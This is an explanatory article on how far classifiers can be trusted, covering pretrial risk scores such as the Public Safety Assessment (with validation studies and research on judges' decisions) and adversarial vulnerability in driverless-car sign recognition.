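# Can classifiers be trusted in courts and driverless cars? Reliability, adversarial vulnerability and assurance

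## Why a good test score may not be enough

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from data, that assigns an input to a category or gives it a score that people then divide into categories. Many US courts use classifiers to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and driverless cars use them to recognise signs, vehicles and people. Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, which is the share of correct answers it gives on examples kept out of its training. A common argument is that test accuracy cannot justify trusting a classifier with somebody's freedom or life, because small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make it err. Some computer scientists apply this argument to courts and cars alike, though the two kinds of system fail in rather different ways.

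### Two decisions

In Hamilton County, Ohio, a person facing a felony charge generally first appears before one of 14 municipal judges, who may take only minutes to decide whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. WCPO's *One decision, made in minutes*, a local news investigation, reports that the judge can learn about the defendant's work, housing, criminal record, money and connections outside the state. In many US courts the judge also sees a risk score. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), turns nine factors about age, criminal history, the current charge and past court appearances into points. Courts run hundreds of thousands of these assessments a year, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that supports the tool. Its *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) explains that the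 score for failure to appear (FTA), meaning a missed court date, runs from 1 to 6, and lower is better. A judge who sees a defendant with a 5 has to decide whether to send that person home, and on what conditions.

A driverless car approaching a junction has less time than a court. Its classifier has to recognise a stop sign in the camera image early enough for the car to brake. Other parts of the car's software may be able to catch a mistake, but no judge weighs the classifier's label against other evidence.

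### Counting the errors

A threshold is the score at which a prediction changes from one category to the other. At any threshold, a classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a false alarm, as when the court flags a defendant who would have come back, or the car brakes for a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. A false negative is a miss, as when a defendant with a low risk score never turns up, or the car fails to detect a stop sign and drives through the junction.

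The figures below are invented, for 1,000 defendants whom a court has released.

| FTA score | People | Predicted to miss court | Missed court | Came to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 |
| 3–4 | 300 | 20% | 60 | 240 |
| 5–6 | 200 | 35% | 70 | 130 |
| All | 1,000 | 18% | 180 | 820 |

Suppose the court treats a score of 5 or 6 as "high risk". It then flags 200 people, including 130 of the 820 who came to court, a false positive rate of 16%. It fails to flag 110 of the 180 who missed court, a false negative rate of 61%. If the court lowers the threshold to 3, the false negative rate falls to 28% and the false positive rate rises to 45%. Which threshold is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the table doesn't show.

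Accuracy is a poor guide here. With the threshold at 5, the tool is right about 760 people in 1,000. A rule that predicted everyone would come to court would be right about 820, but it would be useless because it would never identify anyone who would miss court.

Researchers who study pretrial tools therefore often report the AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court scored higher than a randomly chosen person who attended, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC for the table is 0.67, which is realistic. The Connecticut Sentencing Commission's *Connecticut Pretrial Tool Assessment Report* (2020) puts most existing pretrial tools in the high 0.60s or low 0.70s.

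Calibration, which is separate from ranking, is the agreement between the predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. In the table, the two match exactly in every row (for example, 10% predicted and 50 out of 500 observed). Now suppose the court starts sending text-message reminders, and missed dates halve in every row. The AUC falls only from 0.67 to 0.65, because the ranking of people is much the same. But every predicted rate is now double the true one, so when a judge reads "35%", the person's real chance of missing court is about 17%.

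That is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. *Robustness quantification* (2025), a paper on judging the reliability of individual predictions, observes that people often ignore shift by tacitly assuming that both sets of data come from the same source.

### Average, change and attack

Assessing a system involves three questions: how often it errs on average, how well it performs when conditions change, and how well it performs when someone is trying to make it fail. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same question.

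A sign classifier that is right on 999 of 1,000 test photographs should err on about one sign in a thousand, if tomorrow's signs resemble the photographs. Snow, low sun or a dirty lens may raise the error rate, and testers can't measure the increase from the original photographs if none of them include these conditions. An attacker searches for errors deliberately instead of running into them at random. Someone who can try one sticker arrangement after another may need only one that causes an error, however rare such arrangements are.

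Theoretical computer scientists have long preferred to consider the worst case. They call a problem hard if some instance of it is hard, even when most are easy. Ordinary machine learning, as *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) points out, tries to do well on average and assumes that examples arrive independently from one fixed source. It looks for a rule *f* that makes the probability of *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* small, where *x* is an input drawn from that source and *y* is its correct label. In the adversarial version, an opponent can replace *x* with *x* + *δ* before the classifier answers, where *δ* is the worst change from some permitted set.

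Researchers usually report robust accuracy, which does not fully capture the worst case. It is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under the worst change that a threat model allows. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that robust accuracy is still an average over inputs. A robust accuracy of 60% means that some permitted change defeats the classifier on 40 of every 100 test images, and it does not guarantee that the classifier will read the next road sign correctly.

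Papers use "robustness" in different senses. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) uses it for steady performance under changes that aren't meant to cause failure, and uses "security" or "resilience" for deliberate attacks. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) uses "robustness" for both, divided into non-adversarial and adversarial. A manufacturer who calls a system robust may therefore mean only that it works in conditions such as rain, not that it withstands attack.

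### The argument

Laid out in steps, the case against relying on test accuracy runs like this:

1. Court risk scores and driverless cars affect people's liberty and lives.
2. Trusting such a system requires that it be reliable in the conditions in which people use it.
3. Test accuracy measures only an average over a sample of inputs.
4. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can flip a classifier's answer.
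5. Therefore these systems need stronger assurance than a good test score.

In *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2020) gives examples from both driving and the courts of AI systems that have proved "brittle and unfair". Graffiti on a stop sign makes a classifier fail to recognise it, and risk assessment tools in US courts have turned out to be biased against Black defendants. Wing calls accuracy the machine learning community's gold standard, but she also asks for other properties, including robustness, fairness and security. She proposes formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property across a whole range of inputs, instead of testing the inputs one by one.

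Others have made this case for driverless cars, but not for courts. In *A Report on the TCS Visioning Workshop 2020*, Chawla, Nelson and colleagues (2021) warned that people can easily manipulate existing systems into making mistakes, and gave a self-driving car's detection of pedestrians as an example of what is at stake. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) similarly cite stop signs that classifiers misread as speed limit signs, and add that the consequences grow as such systems move into higher-stakes uses.

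Wing's two examples illustrate different problems. The court case concerns bias, or how errors fall on different groups in ordinary use. Nobody tampered with a defendant's file, and the bias would remain even if someone proved that no small change to a file could flip the score. The stop sign case concerns attack. A sign classifier could be equally accurate in every neighbourhood and still fail when somebody spray-paints a sign.

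The court example does support the step about averages. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) summarises a large literature on the concern that strong average performance can hide fragile behaviour on minority groups or after a shift in the data. Wing does offer a link between the two examples, since one can treat fairness, like robustness, as a property to prove for a whole family of datasets similar to the one at hand. But this shared form of proof doesn't make the graffiti example relevant to bail hearings. According to the published notes of a June 2025 lecture, Wing (2025) mentioned court tools under justice, one of three ethical principles, and listed sensitivity to small input changes elsewhere.

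Jensen and colleagues also discuss parole decisions and driving together, but they explicitly leave out attackers, which avoids the difficulty. They ask how well any impressive result would hold up under realistic changes in the task or the surroundings, a question that applies to courtrooms as much as to roads.

### Where the disagreements lie

The dispute over the stakes is about how much the classifier's output decides, not whether jail and car crashes are serious. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) does not recommend release or detention, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research stresses that the judge always makes the final decision. It describes a validation study in Fulton County, where nearly 40% of the people the court detained had low failure-to-appear (FTA) scores of 1 or 2, while about 10% of those it released had high scores of 5 or 6. These figures would suggest that judges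 departed from the scores only if the judges had seen them, and they may not have, because validation studies can use historical records.

Requiring reliability in the conditions of use is the least controversial step. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the agency is now revising, treats being "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. It borrows a definition of reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions". If those conditions include someone using stickers to attack the system, a reliable system has to resist the attack. Otherwise, a system can count as reliable even if it is easy to sabotage.

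Test accuracy is an average over a sample, and the best-known experiment on how much this matters had mixed results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They copied the original method as closely as they could, taking pictures from the same website and a similar period and giving the paid labellers the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tried, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Designers had not simply tuned their models to the old test either, since later models, which had had more opportunity for such tuning, held up slightly better than earlier ones. The most likely cause was that the new pictures were a little harder,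 because accuracy returned almost exactly to the original scores when the researchers kept only the easiest candidate pictures.

Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old test was a good way to choose between two classifiers. But it was a poor guide to how often the chosen one would be wrong, even with no attacker and no bad weather.

Later work has found that accuracy on the original test does not always predict accuracy after a shift. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that the two tend to rise together, but that models trained on images alone and models trained on images with text fall on two separate lines, so comparing models across the two families can mislead. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the relationship broke down altogether on a set of handwritten digits when wrong labels in the training data were combined with a misleading colour cue.

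Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can make an image classifier give the wrong answer, and the sharpest disagreement is over how much this matters. Gilmer and colleagues, then at Google and Princeton, accept that such changes work but doubt that they matter much for road safety. An attacker who wants to cause a crash at a junction can put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Because wind also knocks signs down, a car has to cope with missing and misread signs whatever its classifier does. A classifier that resists subtle tampering but does worse on ordinary signs is therefore not clearly an improvement.

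This is a strong objection to treating the stop sign as a security problem. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a second reason for concern besides the threat of attack, and the objection is weaker against it. The reason is that adversarial inputs suggest the classifier isn't robust in the first place. Gilmer and colleagues grant something close to this, since they say that learned systems may fail in counterintuitive ways that error on held-out data does not make obvious. The inference from adversarial inputs to poor robustness is less secure for court scores, because it rests largely on experiments with images. A PSA score is calculated from nine factors using a fixed, public table of points, and changing a factor means changing a fact about a person or an entry in a record.

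Someone who accepts every step of this argument can still ask what the stronger assurance should cover. In *Trustworthy AI*, a later version of the 2020 essay, Wing (2021) distinguishes proving a property of a whole car amid traffic, roads and pedestrians from proving a property of the vision model inside it. A proof that no sticker can change the model's output would not cover the sign lying in the ditch. A proof about the whole car could, but it would need a description of everything the car might encounter, and Wing leaves open how anyone could trust that description.

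## How courts score flight risk

The Public Safety Assessment is the most widely used pretrial tool in the United States. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reports that hundreds of localities in at least 26 states have adopted it. At the start of 2026, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts were using it. The tool is free, the whole calculation fits on a sheet of paper, and staff can complete it from court records without interviewing anyone. It predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing, though people often call this "flight risk".

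### From a record to a score

The researchers who built the PSA collected past cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Only about half of the cases, some 750,000, were usable, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Readiness*. In the rest, the person had been in detention or the data were incomplete. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact about a person shifts the odds of an outcome. Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the developers, is quoted in a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) as saying that the tool's points are the odds ratios from those regressions, rounded to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in new places.

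Four of the nine factors count towards the failure-to-appear score, with these points from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research:

| Factor | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | Yes | 1 |
| Prior conviction of any kind | Yes | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | One | 2 |
| | Two or more | 4 |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | Yes | 1 |

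The software converts the total, which runs from 0 to 7, to a score from 1 to 6. No points gives a score of 1, one point gives 2, two points give 3, three or four give 4, five or six give 5, and seven give 6. Only a person with the maximum on all four factors gets a 6. Past missed court dates supply up to five of the seven points, so the score depends largely on whether someone has missed court before.

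Ellis, an invented defendant, is 29 and under arrest for felony theft. He was already on release for an earlier drug charge (1 point) and has one misdemeanour conviction (1 point). He missed a hearing eight months ago (2 points) and another four years ago (1 point). His total is five points, which gives him a score of 5.

Ellis also gets a score for new criminal arrest, which uses seven factors and a different set of points. He gets 3 points for his pending charge, 1 for his conviction and 1 for his recent missed hearing. Those five points convert to a 4 on another scale of 1 to 6. He has only two of the four points required for a separate flag for new violent arrest, so he isn't flagged.

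Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits staff from scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and requires every report to show all nine factors and the three scores separately. A defence lawyer can therefore redo the arithmetic for Ellis in a minute, but can't tell from it whether the entries in his record are right.

### From a score to conditions

The PSA produces only scores. Each jurisdiction writes its own table, usually called a release conditions matrix, which matches each pair of scores to a recommended level of supervision. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that this matching is a policy choice. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and jail staff agree on the supervision they want for a typical person with each pair of scores. When they first agree on it, they don't know how often people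 with those scores come to court locally.

*Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and Guerin, 2022) sets out the matrix for the New Mexico county that includes Albuquerque. In the version below, "none" means release without supervision, and the numbers are monitoring levels from 1 (lightest) to 4.

| FTA score | New arrest 1 | New arrest 2 | New arrest 3 | New arrest 4 | New arrest 5 | New arrest 6 |
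|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | none | none | 1 | 3 | 4 | – |
| 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4* |
| 4 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4* |
| 5 | – | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4* | 4* |
| 6 | – | – | – | 4* | 4* | 4* |

*Until April 2023 these cells read "detain", with release under maximum conditions as the alternative.

The dashes mark combinations that cannot occur, because the two scales share factors. A 6 for failure to appear requires a pending charge, a conviction and two recent missed court dates, and those alone give a new-arrest score of at least 4.

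Ellis, with scores of 5 and 4, would get level 3 in Albuquerque. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the same scores lead to "intensive supervision", with two meetings and two phone calls a month.

If Ellis had missed one more hearing in the past two years, he would have seven points and a score of 6. He would then be on level 4 under Bernalillo County's matrix, and under the New Orleans matrix he would go to a detention hearing. The same could happen without another missed day in court, because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells staff to count missed dates case by case. If the hearing he missed eight months ago had covered two separate cases, it would have counted as two recent failures.

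New Mexico has since moved away from linking scores to detention. Severson and Ferguson (2024) explain in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* that the county removed the word "detain" from its matrix because the tool was never meant to recommend detention. The scores and the actual supervision stayed the same. According to Criminal Legal News' *New Mexico Supreme Court Revises Rules Governing Pretrial Release*, the state's district courts may use a risk score to help set supervision, but not to decide whether to hold someone.

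### Missing a hearing is not fleeing

The PSA counts a failure to appear when a person missed at least one hearing before the case was decided and the court responded with a warrant, a summons or something similar. Under the scoring manual, this includes defendants who were in hospital that day and those who missed a hearing after the court sent a summons, even if no record shows that it arrived. A warrant that the judge later cancels still counts, unless the judge cancels it on the day of issue. The manual excuses people who were in jail at the time. Staff may use only official records and nothing that the person tells them, so they can pass an explanation on to the judge but can't change the score.

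The outcome is a single yes or no for the whole case, so someone who oversleeps once and comes to court the next morning can count the same as someone who leaves the country. The validation studies below do not separate the two either.

The scale can also miss people who are likely to flee. None of its four factors concerns passports, money or family abroad, although a judge may hear about these at the bail hearing. A wealthy first-time defendant with strong reasons to flee would score 1, so a low score is only weak evidence that a person won't flee. The term "flight risk" also suggests an intention to flee, but a high score is weak evidence of that because the scale doesn't measure intention.

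The wording matters because a text message may help somebody who forgets court dates but won't stop somebody who plans to flee. The guide to the matrix says that reminders can improve appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent. Presumably this means that they cut missed dates by that much, since a 76% appearance rate could not rise by half. The guide also says that well-designed studies have not shown that making people pay money before release improves attendance. Two studies found that supervision helped people with moderate or high scores, and two found no benefit, or even harm, for people with low scores.

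### The New Mexico validation

A validation study compares people's risk scores with what they went on to do. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, December 2025) did this for felony cases in New Mexico. The researchers received 53,268 cases from six judicial districts but could use only 10,872, about one in five. Some cases lacked complete outcomes or enough time between release and the end of the case. The researchers also excluded whole districts because their jail records were unreliable. Release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and many of the rest were handwritten or badly scanned. The First District, around Santa Fe, and the Thirteenth, which covers Sandoval, Cibola and Valencia counties, supplied all the usable cases, with 76% coming from the Thirteenth.

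The table gives their results for court appearance. The last two columns follow from the published rates, so they are approximate.

| FTA score | Cases | Came to court | Missed court | Share of all who missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,875 | 90.0% | 288 | 11% |
| 2 | 3,069 | 83.2% | 516 | 19% |
| 3 | 2,013 | 72.8% | 548 | 21% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 63.3% | 440 | 17% |
| 5 | 1,004 | 50.0% | 502 | 19% |
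| 6 | 710 | 48.5% | 366 | 14% |

The court appearance rate falls with each increase in the score, so the score carries information. But the gap between 5 and 6 is small enough to be due to chance. This matters in places like New Orleans, where that one-point difference can determine whether a defendant gets supervised release or a detention hearing.

Of the 710 people with the highest score, about 344 came to all their hearings and 366 missed at least one. Those 366 were only about 14% of everyone who missed court. Half of the people who missed court had scores of 1 to 3, because so many defendants have low scores.

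The AUC was 0.713 for court appearance and 0.678 for new criminal activity. The share of people with no new criminal activity fell from 92.0% at score 1 to 59.6% at score 6. The violence flag had an AUC of only 0.584. Among the 1,388 flagged people, 87.3% had no new violent offence on record, compared with 95.3% of people without a flag. Unflagged people accounted for roughly seven in ten of the recorded cases of new violence.

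The scores still predicted all three outcomes after Severson and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, supervision, court and time at liberty. For each extra point on the failure-to-appear scale, the odds of coming to court fell by about 25%.

Severson and colleagues could say little about racial bias, which Wing alleges in court tools, because race was unknown for 64.6% of the sample and the records identified only 78 people as Black. They could compare the sexes, and the failure-to-appear score ranked men (0.703) and women (0.730) about equally well.

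The study was meant to exclude anyone held in jail until their case ended, yet it lists only 83.4% of the sample as released before trial. If the others were in jail, they could not have missed a hearing, so the true appearance rates for released people would be lower than those in the table.

Severson and colleagues trained two machine learning models on the same factors and examined which ones the predictions relied on most. Missed court dates more than two years old ranked highest and recent ones near the bottom, although the PSA gives recent ones up to four times as many points. This is only weak evidence against the points, because such models can divide credit between overlapping factors rather arbitrarily. In Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson had found recent missed dates to be the better predictor.

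### What the errors cost

In the New Mexico data, a court that treats only a score of 6 as high risk correctly flags 14% of the people who will miss court and wrongly flags 4% of those who will come. Lowering the threshold to 5 raises these figures to 33% and 10%. A threshold of 4 gives 49% and 20%, and a threshold of 3 gives 70% and 37%.

Which of these is best depends on what the court does to the people it flags. Let *a* be the harm of restricting someone who would have come to court anyway, and *b* the harm of a missed hearing that the restriction would have prevented. If a share *p* of the people with a given score would miss court, restricting them does more good than harm only when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

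If jailing one person needlessly is twice as bad as one missed hearing, *p* must be above two-thirds to justify jail. No score in New Mexico reaches that threshold, since even among people who scored 6, only 51.5% missed court. The formula also favors jail, because it counts no harm from jailing a person who would have missed a hearing.

Text reminders are worth sending to any group in which more than about 6% of people would miss court, if the nuisance of a reminder is a fiftieth as bad as a missed hearing and a reminder prevents one missed hearing in three. That includes people with a score of 1, 10% of whom missed court. New Orleans sends reminders at every risk level, which is sensible on these numbers.

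The weights *a* and *b* are value judgements that no validation study can supply. Needless detention harms the defendant, while much of the harm from a missed hearing falls on victims, witnesses and the court. Severson and colleagues ask courts to decide explicitly how much of each kind of error they will tolerate.

### Equal ranking, unequal risk

The tool had almost the same AUC for court appearance in the two New Mexico districts, 0.704 in the First and 0.700 in the Thirteenth. But 65.0% of defendants came to court in the First District and 78.9% in the Thirteenth. Comparing only the AUCs would miss this difference because, as in the earlier example of text-message reminders, the ranking can stay much the same while the risk changes.

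Part of the gap may arise because defendants in the First District have higher scores. Across all the cases that Severson and colleagues received, the average score was 3.15 there and 2.66 in the Thirteenth. Each additional point goes with about 8 fewer appearances per 100 people, so the difference in scores would explain perhaps 4 of the 14 percentage points. If that rough estimate is right, defendants in the First District are more likely to miss a hearing than defendants with the same score in the Thirteenth, and a First District judge who relied on the combined table would underestimate the risk. The remaining difference could come from the courts as much as from the defendants, for example from how long cases take.

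Differences of this size are common. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* summarises studies in which the share of released people who missed court ranged from 16% in Fulton County, Georgia, to 32.5% in Pierce County, Washington. Severson and colleagues suggest giving courts the predicted probabilities along with the scores, which would help only if the probabilities were specific to each court's area.

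Two other county studies show how much the tool's performance can vary. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) covers felonies and misdemeanours in central Illinois. Zottola and colleagues studied a South Dakota county where most defendants in the sample were Native American.

| Place | Cases | Missed court, all | Missed at score 1 | Missed at score 6 | AUC |
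|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, two districts | 10,872 | 24% | 10.0% | 51.5% | 0.71 |
| McLean County | 6,345 | 18% | 9.1% | 51.8% | 0.70 |
| Pennington County | 4,570 | 37% | 32.9% | 41.4% | 0.55 |

Verbal grades such as "fair" and "good" can't be compared across such studies. Severson and colleagues call an AUC between 0.64 and 0.70 "fair", while Zottola and colleagues call it "good". New Mexico's violence flag, which Severson and colleagues rate as poor, would have been rated "fair" in the South Dakota study.

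The results in McLean County look much like those in New Mexico, though risk rose little from a score of 1 to 2 and much more in the middle of the scale. The score also ranked white defendants by risk more accurately than Black defendants. Oddly, a history of missed court dates in the past two years correlated more strongly with missing court than the full score did, so the other three factors may have added little in McLean County. Greiner and colleagues also warn that a good tool can look worse than it is if judges act on its high scores, a problem that affects any comparison between risk scores and judges.

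In Pennington County, the score barely predicted whether defendants would appear in court. Its AUC was 0.64 for white defendants and 0.48 for Native Americans, which is slightly worse than guessing. Appearance rates should fall as the score rises. For white defendants they fell from 84.2% at score 1 to 53.3% at score 6, but for Native Americans they rose from 43.3% to 59.7%. About 200 Native American defendants had the lowest possible score, and more than half of them missed court.

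Some of this may come from poor records. Zottola and colleagues could use only 4,570 of 20,326 cases, all of them people released on a promise to return, and the data didn't show how long anyone had been free. The county's system also let staff record only whichever came first, a missed hearing or a new arrest. The 1,697 people with a new arrest on record therefore count as having come to court, even if they later missed a hearing. If people with high scores were arrested more often, this rule would hide many of their missed hearings and make the score look less useful than it was. But the rule can't explain the many missed hearings among Native Americans with a score of 1, because it can only hide missed hearings.

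Judges and jail staff in the county use the scores when deciding on release. Zottola and colleagues recommend that the county stop using the failure-to-appear score to set release conditions and use it, if at all, only to offer people voluntary help getting to court.

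## Whether risk scores improve judges' decisions

A risk score can rank defendants well without improving a judge's decisions, because the judge may already rank them better or may ignore the score. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) therefore ask separately how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. Validation studies like the one in New Mexico address only the first question. The second is harder to answer because many outcomes are missing.

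### The missing outcomes

A court finds out whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if it releases that defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the judge releases the 60 who have a relative in the courtroom and jails the other 40.

| Group | People | Would miss court if released | Rate | Outcome on record? |
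|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative in court, released | 60 | 12 | 20% | Yes |
| No relative in court, jailed | 40 | 20 | 50% | No |
| All | 100 | 32 | 32% | Only for the 60 |

A model trained on the court's data would predict a 20% risk of missing court for each of the 100 defendants, and it would look perfectly calibrated when tested on released defendants. If the court relied on these predictions and released everyone, 32 people would miss court instead of the expected 20.

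Now suppose that having a relative in court makes no difference, and that only 8 of the 40 people in jail would have missed a hearing. The court's data would be the same, so nobody could tell from them whether this judge is perceptive or is jailing 40 people for no good reason.

The same gap affects validation studies of the PSA, which leave out people who stayed in jail. Those people might have done worse than released defendants with the same scores.

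### Strict and lenient judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) avoids much of this problem by using data on 758,027 release decisions that New York City judges made between November 2008 and November 2013. State law told those judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, whereas judges in most states also consider the risk of new crimes. This makes it fair to compare the New York judges with a model that predicts only missed court dates. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for missing court in New York, so its headline reductions in crime are reductions in missed court dates.

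The model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds small decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs were age, the current charge and the criminal record, including past missed court dates. The researchers trained it on released defendants and tested it on a separate set of cases. Its AUC was 0.707, close to the PSA's in New Mexico, but an AUC doesn't show whether a model would help judges. That also depends on how well judges already rank defendants by risk, since even an excellent model would add nothing if their ranking were perfect.

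Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and thought jail was worse than the risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges, whom defendants get more or less by chance, depending on who is working that day. If strict judges ranked defendants as the model does, they would jail the people whom lenient judges jail and then the riskiest of the rest. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. All of those extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The extra detentions cut missed court dates by 9.9%, whereas jailing the same number of extra people in the model's order would have cut them by 20.1%.

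This comparison only adds detentions to those that the lenient judges chose, and the court has outcomes for everyone those judges released, so nobody has to guess what people in jail would have done. It could still mislead if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden risks, but the researchers checked for this and found no sign of it.

They then simulated letting the model decide every case. If it released the same share of defendants as the judges did, missed court dates would fall by about 25%. If it allowed the same number of missed dates, the share of defendants in jail would fall from 26.4% to 15.4%, a drop of about 42%. These figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, an assumption that fails in the table above. The researchers therefore also tried the worst case, in which every person jailed by the most lenient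 judges would have missed court. The gains shrank but were still large, at roughly 14% fewer missed dates or 19% fewer people in jail.

In a similar simulation with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, the model cut either missed court dates and new arrests by 18.8% or jailing by 24.5%. All these simulations assume that judges always follow the model, so they show what better ranking could achieve, not what a court would get by buying the software.

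Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the judges, using only the recorded facts of each case. It ranked defendants better than the judges did. Judges also know things that aren't in the record, such as how a defendant behaves in court, but on average this made their decisions worse. One likely reason, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, is that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to be hard on low-risk people facing serious ones.

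### How many judges make mistakes

The judges may have been pursuing aims that the model ignored. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) presents a test for prediction mistakes that allows for most such aims.

Comparing a strict judge with a lenient one can reveal errors in the strict judge's predictions. Suppose the lenient judge releases 95 of 100 defendants with good records, and 5 of those released miss court. Even if all 5 defendants she jails would have missed court too, the total can't be more than 10. Because defendants are assigned to judges by chance, about the same limit applies to 100 similar defendants before the strict judge. If she releases 80, of whom 4 miss court, then at most 6 of the 20 she jails would have done so, or 30%. Suppose she also releases some defendants with bad records, and 45% of them miss court. She is then jailing people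 whose risk is at most 30% while releasing others whose risk is 45%. If her predictions are accurate, neither her strictness nor her knowledge of things that aren't in the file can explain that pattern.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who together had heard 243,118. At least five of these judges (20%) made systematic mistakes, reacting too little to differences in defendants' risk of not returning to court. The 20% is a share of judges, but Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* misreported it as meaning that algorithms would be 20% more accurate.

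The test assumes that how lenient judges want to be depends only on factors recorded in the data, such as a defendant's age or whether the charge is a felony. If a judge releases a mother out of concern for her small children, despite a high risk that she will miss court, and the data don't record that she has children, the test can wrongly count the release as a misjudgment of her risk. The data also predate 2019, when New York greatly changed its bail rules.

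Replacing the judges who fail the test with a statistical rule would do at least as well as the current system, under a range of views about how bad jail is compared with a missed hearing. If the rule replaced every judge, it would have what Rambachan calls "ambiguous effects", because whether it did better would depend on those views.

### When judges overrule the tool

Judges can ignore a risk tool's recommendation, and they often do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges had long had a tool that recommended release or detention. They compared the defendants each judge released with the same number chosen by the tool. The numbers have to match because a lenient judge's defendants will miss more hearings than a strict tool's, even if the judge predicts better. For people the tool would have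 released but the judge jailed, they estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from strict judges to increasingly lenient ones.

Overruling the tool raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule.

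The other 10% of judges beat it. The study covered 62 judges, so this group is only about six people, and any account of their skill is tentative. They were much less likely than their colleagues to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also treated an out-of-state address as a warning, though it predicts little. They became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

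If those patterns hold elsewhere, a single rule about overrides will not suit every judge. Requiring all judges to follow the tool would prevent most of the bad overrides, but also the good ones. But a court would need years of outcome data to find out which judges override it well.

### The Dane County trial

Unlike these studies, an experiment by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab compared the same kind of hearing with and without a tool. It ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The researchers randomly assigned half of first hearings to go ahead with the PSA and a recommendation from the county's matrix, and half to go ahead without them. At each hearing, a court commissioner, acting as the judge, chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything.

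In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| | Hearings without the PSA (943) | Hearings with the PSA (948) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Court set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Court and tool disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

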